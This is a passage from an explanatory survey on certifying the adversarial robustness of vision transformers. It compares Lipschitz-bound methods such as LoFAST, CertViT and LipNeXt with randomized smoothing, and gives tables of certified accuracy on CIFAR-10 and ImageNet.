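Havens and colleagues assume that attention weights can change by as much as the scores. Using the constant 1/2, which means the weights change at most half as much, would halve the second part of the bound. The certificates would improve only a little where the first part dominates, as it did in their tests at small radii.

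The researchers kept the standard attention formula but changed the rest of the network. They constrained the patch embedding and feed-forward blocks to never increase distances, limited the value and output matrices, and replaced layer normalisation with a step that shortens a vector only when its length exceeds a threshold. Very strict limits on the matrices reduced clean accuracy.

The table compares LoFAST with α,β-CROWN on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using classifiers with vectors of length 128. A dash marks a run that failed because of numerical overflow.

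| Layers | Method | $r=0.02$ | $r=0.05$ | $r=0.1$ | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2% | 14.1% | – | 6.7 |
| 3 | LoFAST | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 0.055 |
| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9% | – | – | 13.3 |
| 4 | LoFAST | 28.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7% | – | – | 20.4 |
| 5 | LoFAST | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.094 |

LoFAST is over a hundred times faster than α,β-CROWN but much looser at the smallest radius. Its certified accuracy falls with depth at every radius, while α,β-CROWN's rises with depth at radius 0.02. This suggests that LoFAST's certified accuracy falls at that radius because its bound loosens, not because deeper networks are less robust. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on networks with six or more layers.

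Running LoFAST first and then α,β-CROWN on the remaining images raised certified accuracy at $r=0.05$ from 14.35% to 20.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.45% to 29.51% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At $r=0.02$ the combination certified no extra images on either dataset, but it cut the average time per image by more than half.

### CertViT and large pretrained transformers

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) applied Lipschitz bounds to much larger models. It started from transformers pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and replaced the attention score with the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example with tokens 0, $t$ and $-t$, the attention weights on the distant tokens then shrink like $e^{-t^2}$, faster than $t^2$ grows. This L2 attention has a Lipschitz constant when queries and keys share a matrix.

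CertViT then adjusts each layer in alternating steps. One step moves every weight towards zero, which lowers the Lipschitz bound, and the other keeps the layer's outputs close to the originals. A final round of training recovers some of the lost accuracy.

The largest converted model had 304 million parameters before conversion, but only the two smallest models received any certificates. The table gives selected results at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, with parameter counts from before conversion. DeiT is a version of the vision transformer designed to train on less data.

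| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 5.7 million | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-T | 5.7 million | 67.2% | 31.6% | 17.3% | 13.6 |
| ViT-S/16 | 22.0 million | 69.2% | 51.3% | 0% | 72.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.5 million | 73.2% | 59.3% | 0% | 1,720 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304.1 million | 77.8% | 74.8% | 0% | $1.7\times10^9$ |

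An image needs a margin of about 2.2 for a certificate at this radius when the constant is 10.9, and about 340 million with the bound for ViT-L/16. Across the models in the table, certified accuracy falls to zero as size grows while accuracy under attack mostly rises, and the gap between them widens from about 11 points to almost 75. Gupta and Verma blame the bound, which loosens as networks get deeper and larger. The attack covered only 1,000 images and could have missed counterexamples, so the true gap for the largest model may be smaller than 75 points.

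On CIFAR-10, CertViT reached a certified accuracy of 33.1% for a six-layer vision transformer and 69.1% for a small convolutional network at the same radius. Accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on robust accuracy, was 42.7% for the transformer and 69.8% for the convolutional network. Certification may therefore have missed up to 9.6 percentage points of the transformer's robust accuracy, compared with 0.7 for the convolutional network. In October 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking* still reported no known transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

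### Removing attention

Later designs keep much of a vision transformer's structure but use simpler operations to mix patches. *LipShiFT* (2025) mixes them with shifts, and additional augmented images raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two points. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) is much larger. It moves part of each position's vector to a neighbouring position and applies orthogonal matrices before and after. A shift preserves distances because it only rearranges numbers.

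The largest LipNeXt model, with two billion parameters, reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. The dot-product version of ViT-L/16, which offers no guarantee, had a clean accuracy of 82.6%, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy.

Certified accuracy rose with size in these networks. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, at a radius of 1, quadrupling the width raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but going to 128 layers did not help. So large models need not have loose bounds if their designers control the Lipschitz constant from the start. Hu and colleagues left out attention because they saw no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant.

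### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids bounding the network at all. It builds a new classifier $g$ from a base classifier $f$ by adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel and choosing the class that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\bigl[f(x+\eta)=c\bigr],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

If the leading class has a probability of at least $p>1/2$, the answer of $g$ cannot change within the Euclidean radius

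$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. A probability of 0.84 gives a radius of about σ, and 0.977 gives about 2σ.

The formula is easiest to understand when a flat boundary separates the leading class from the rest. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it follows a one-dimensional normal distribution. If the leading class has probability $p$, the image must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the boundary. Moving the image straight to the boundary reduces the probability to one half, so the class loses its majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in their 2019 paper that a flat boundary is the worst case, so with any other base classifier that has the same $p$, the image can move at least as far before the class loses its majority.

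The proof uses only how often $f$ gives each answer, so it applies whether $f$ contains ReLUs, attention or layer normalisation, and the number of layers does not enter the formula. It uses no relaxation, so there is no slack to build up. The certified radius can still be smaller than the true one, because $p$ does not determine the shape of the boundary.

In practice, users can't compute $p$ exactly, so they estimate it by running the base classifier many times. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses noise with σ = 0.25, 100 samples to choose the class, and another 10,000 to find a lower bound on $p$. The bound may be wrong with probability 0.001. If the bound is below one half, the classifier abstains.

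The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 samples agree, the lower bound on $p$ is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80 at σ = 0.25. Using 100,000 samples raises the maximum radius only to 0.95. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 14, far more than any radius that can be certified at that noise level.

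A classifier trained on clean photographs usually fails under so much noise. Two remedies are to train it on noisy images or to put a denoiser in front of it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser and a large pretrained vision transformer as the classifier. They reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. An image certified at 0.5 is also certified at any smaller radius, so this result implies at least 71% at 36/255 (about 0.14), where the largest LipNeXt model reaches 41.2%.

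Smoothing therefore does much better on this measure and works with full-size attention models, but its guarantee is weaker. It covers the smoothed classifier, not the transformer inside it, which may still be easy to attack. It also holds only with high probability, so with an error rate of 0.001 per image, a test set of 10,000 could contain about ten false certificates. The guarantee also requires using the smoothed classifier, which runs the transformer thousands of times for each certified answer instead of once.

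### Comparing balls with boxes

Smoothing and most Lipschitz methods certify Euclidean balls, while the verifiers in the earlier sections mostly certify ε-boxes around images. One cannot set the percentages side by side, even when the radii look alike. A ball does imply a guarantee for a smaller box, however. The corners of an ε-box in $n$ dimensions lie $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ from its centre, so a ball of radius $r$ contains the box when

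$$\varepsilon\le\frac{r}{\sqrt n}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt n$ is about 55.4. The table converts some of the results above. Its LipNeXt model has 512 million parameters and was trained with additional synthetic images.

| Model | Certified region | Certified accuracy | Largest ε-box covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MTL-IBP | box, ε = 2/255 | 64.54% | 2/255 |
| LipNeXt | ball, $r$ = 108/255 | 55.8% | 1.95/255 |
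| LipNeXt | ball, $r$ = 36/255 | 81.7% | 0.65/255 |
| Vision transformer, CertViT | ball, $r$ = 36/255 | 33.1% | 0.65/255 |
| Three-layer vision transformer, LoFAST | ball, $r$ = 0.05 | 16.0% | 0.23/255 |

LipNeXt's certified accuracy comes within nine points of the interval-trained network's on almost the same box, although LipNeXt was trained for robustness on balls. Its clean accuracy is higher, at 92.7%. The guarantees for the two transformers cover only boxes with radii well below the usual 1/255.

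The conversion becomes less useful as images grow. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt n$ is about 388, so a ball of radius 0.5 covers a box of 0.33/255. Covering a box of 1/255 would take a radius of about 1.5, three times the radius at which smoothing certified 71% of ImageNet images.
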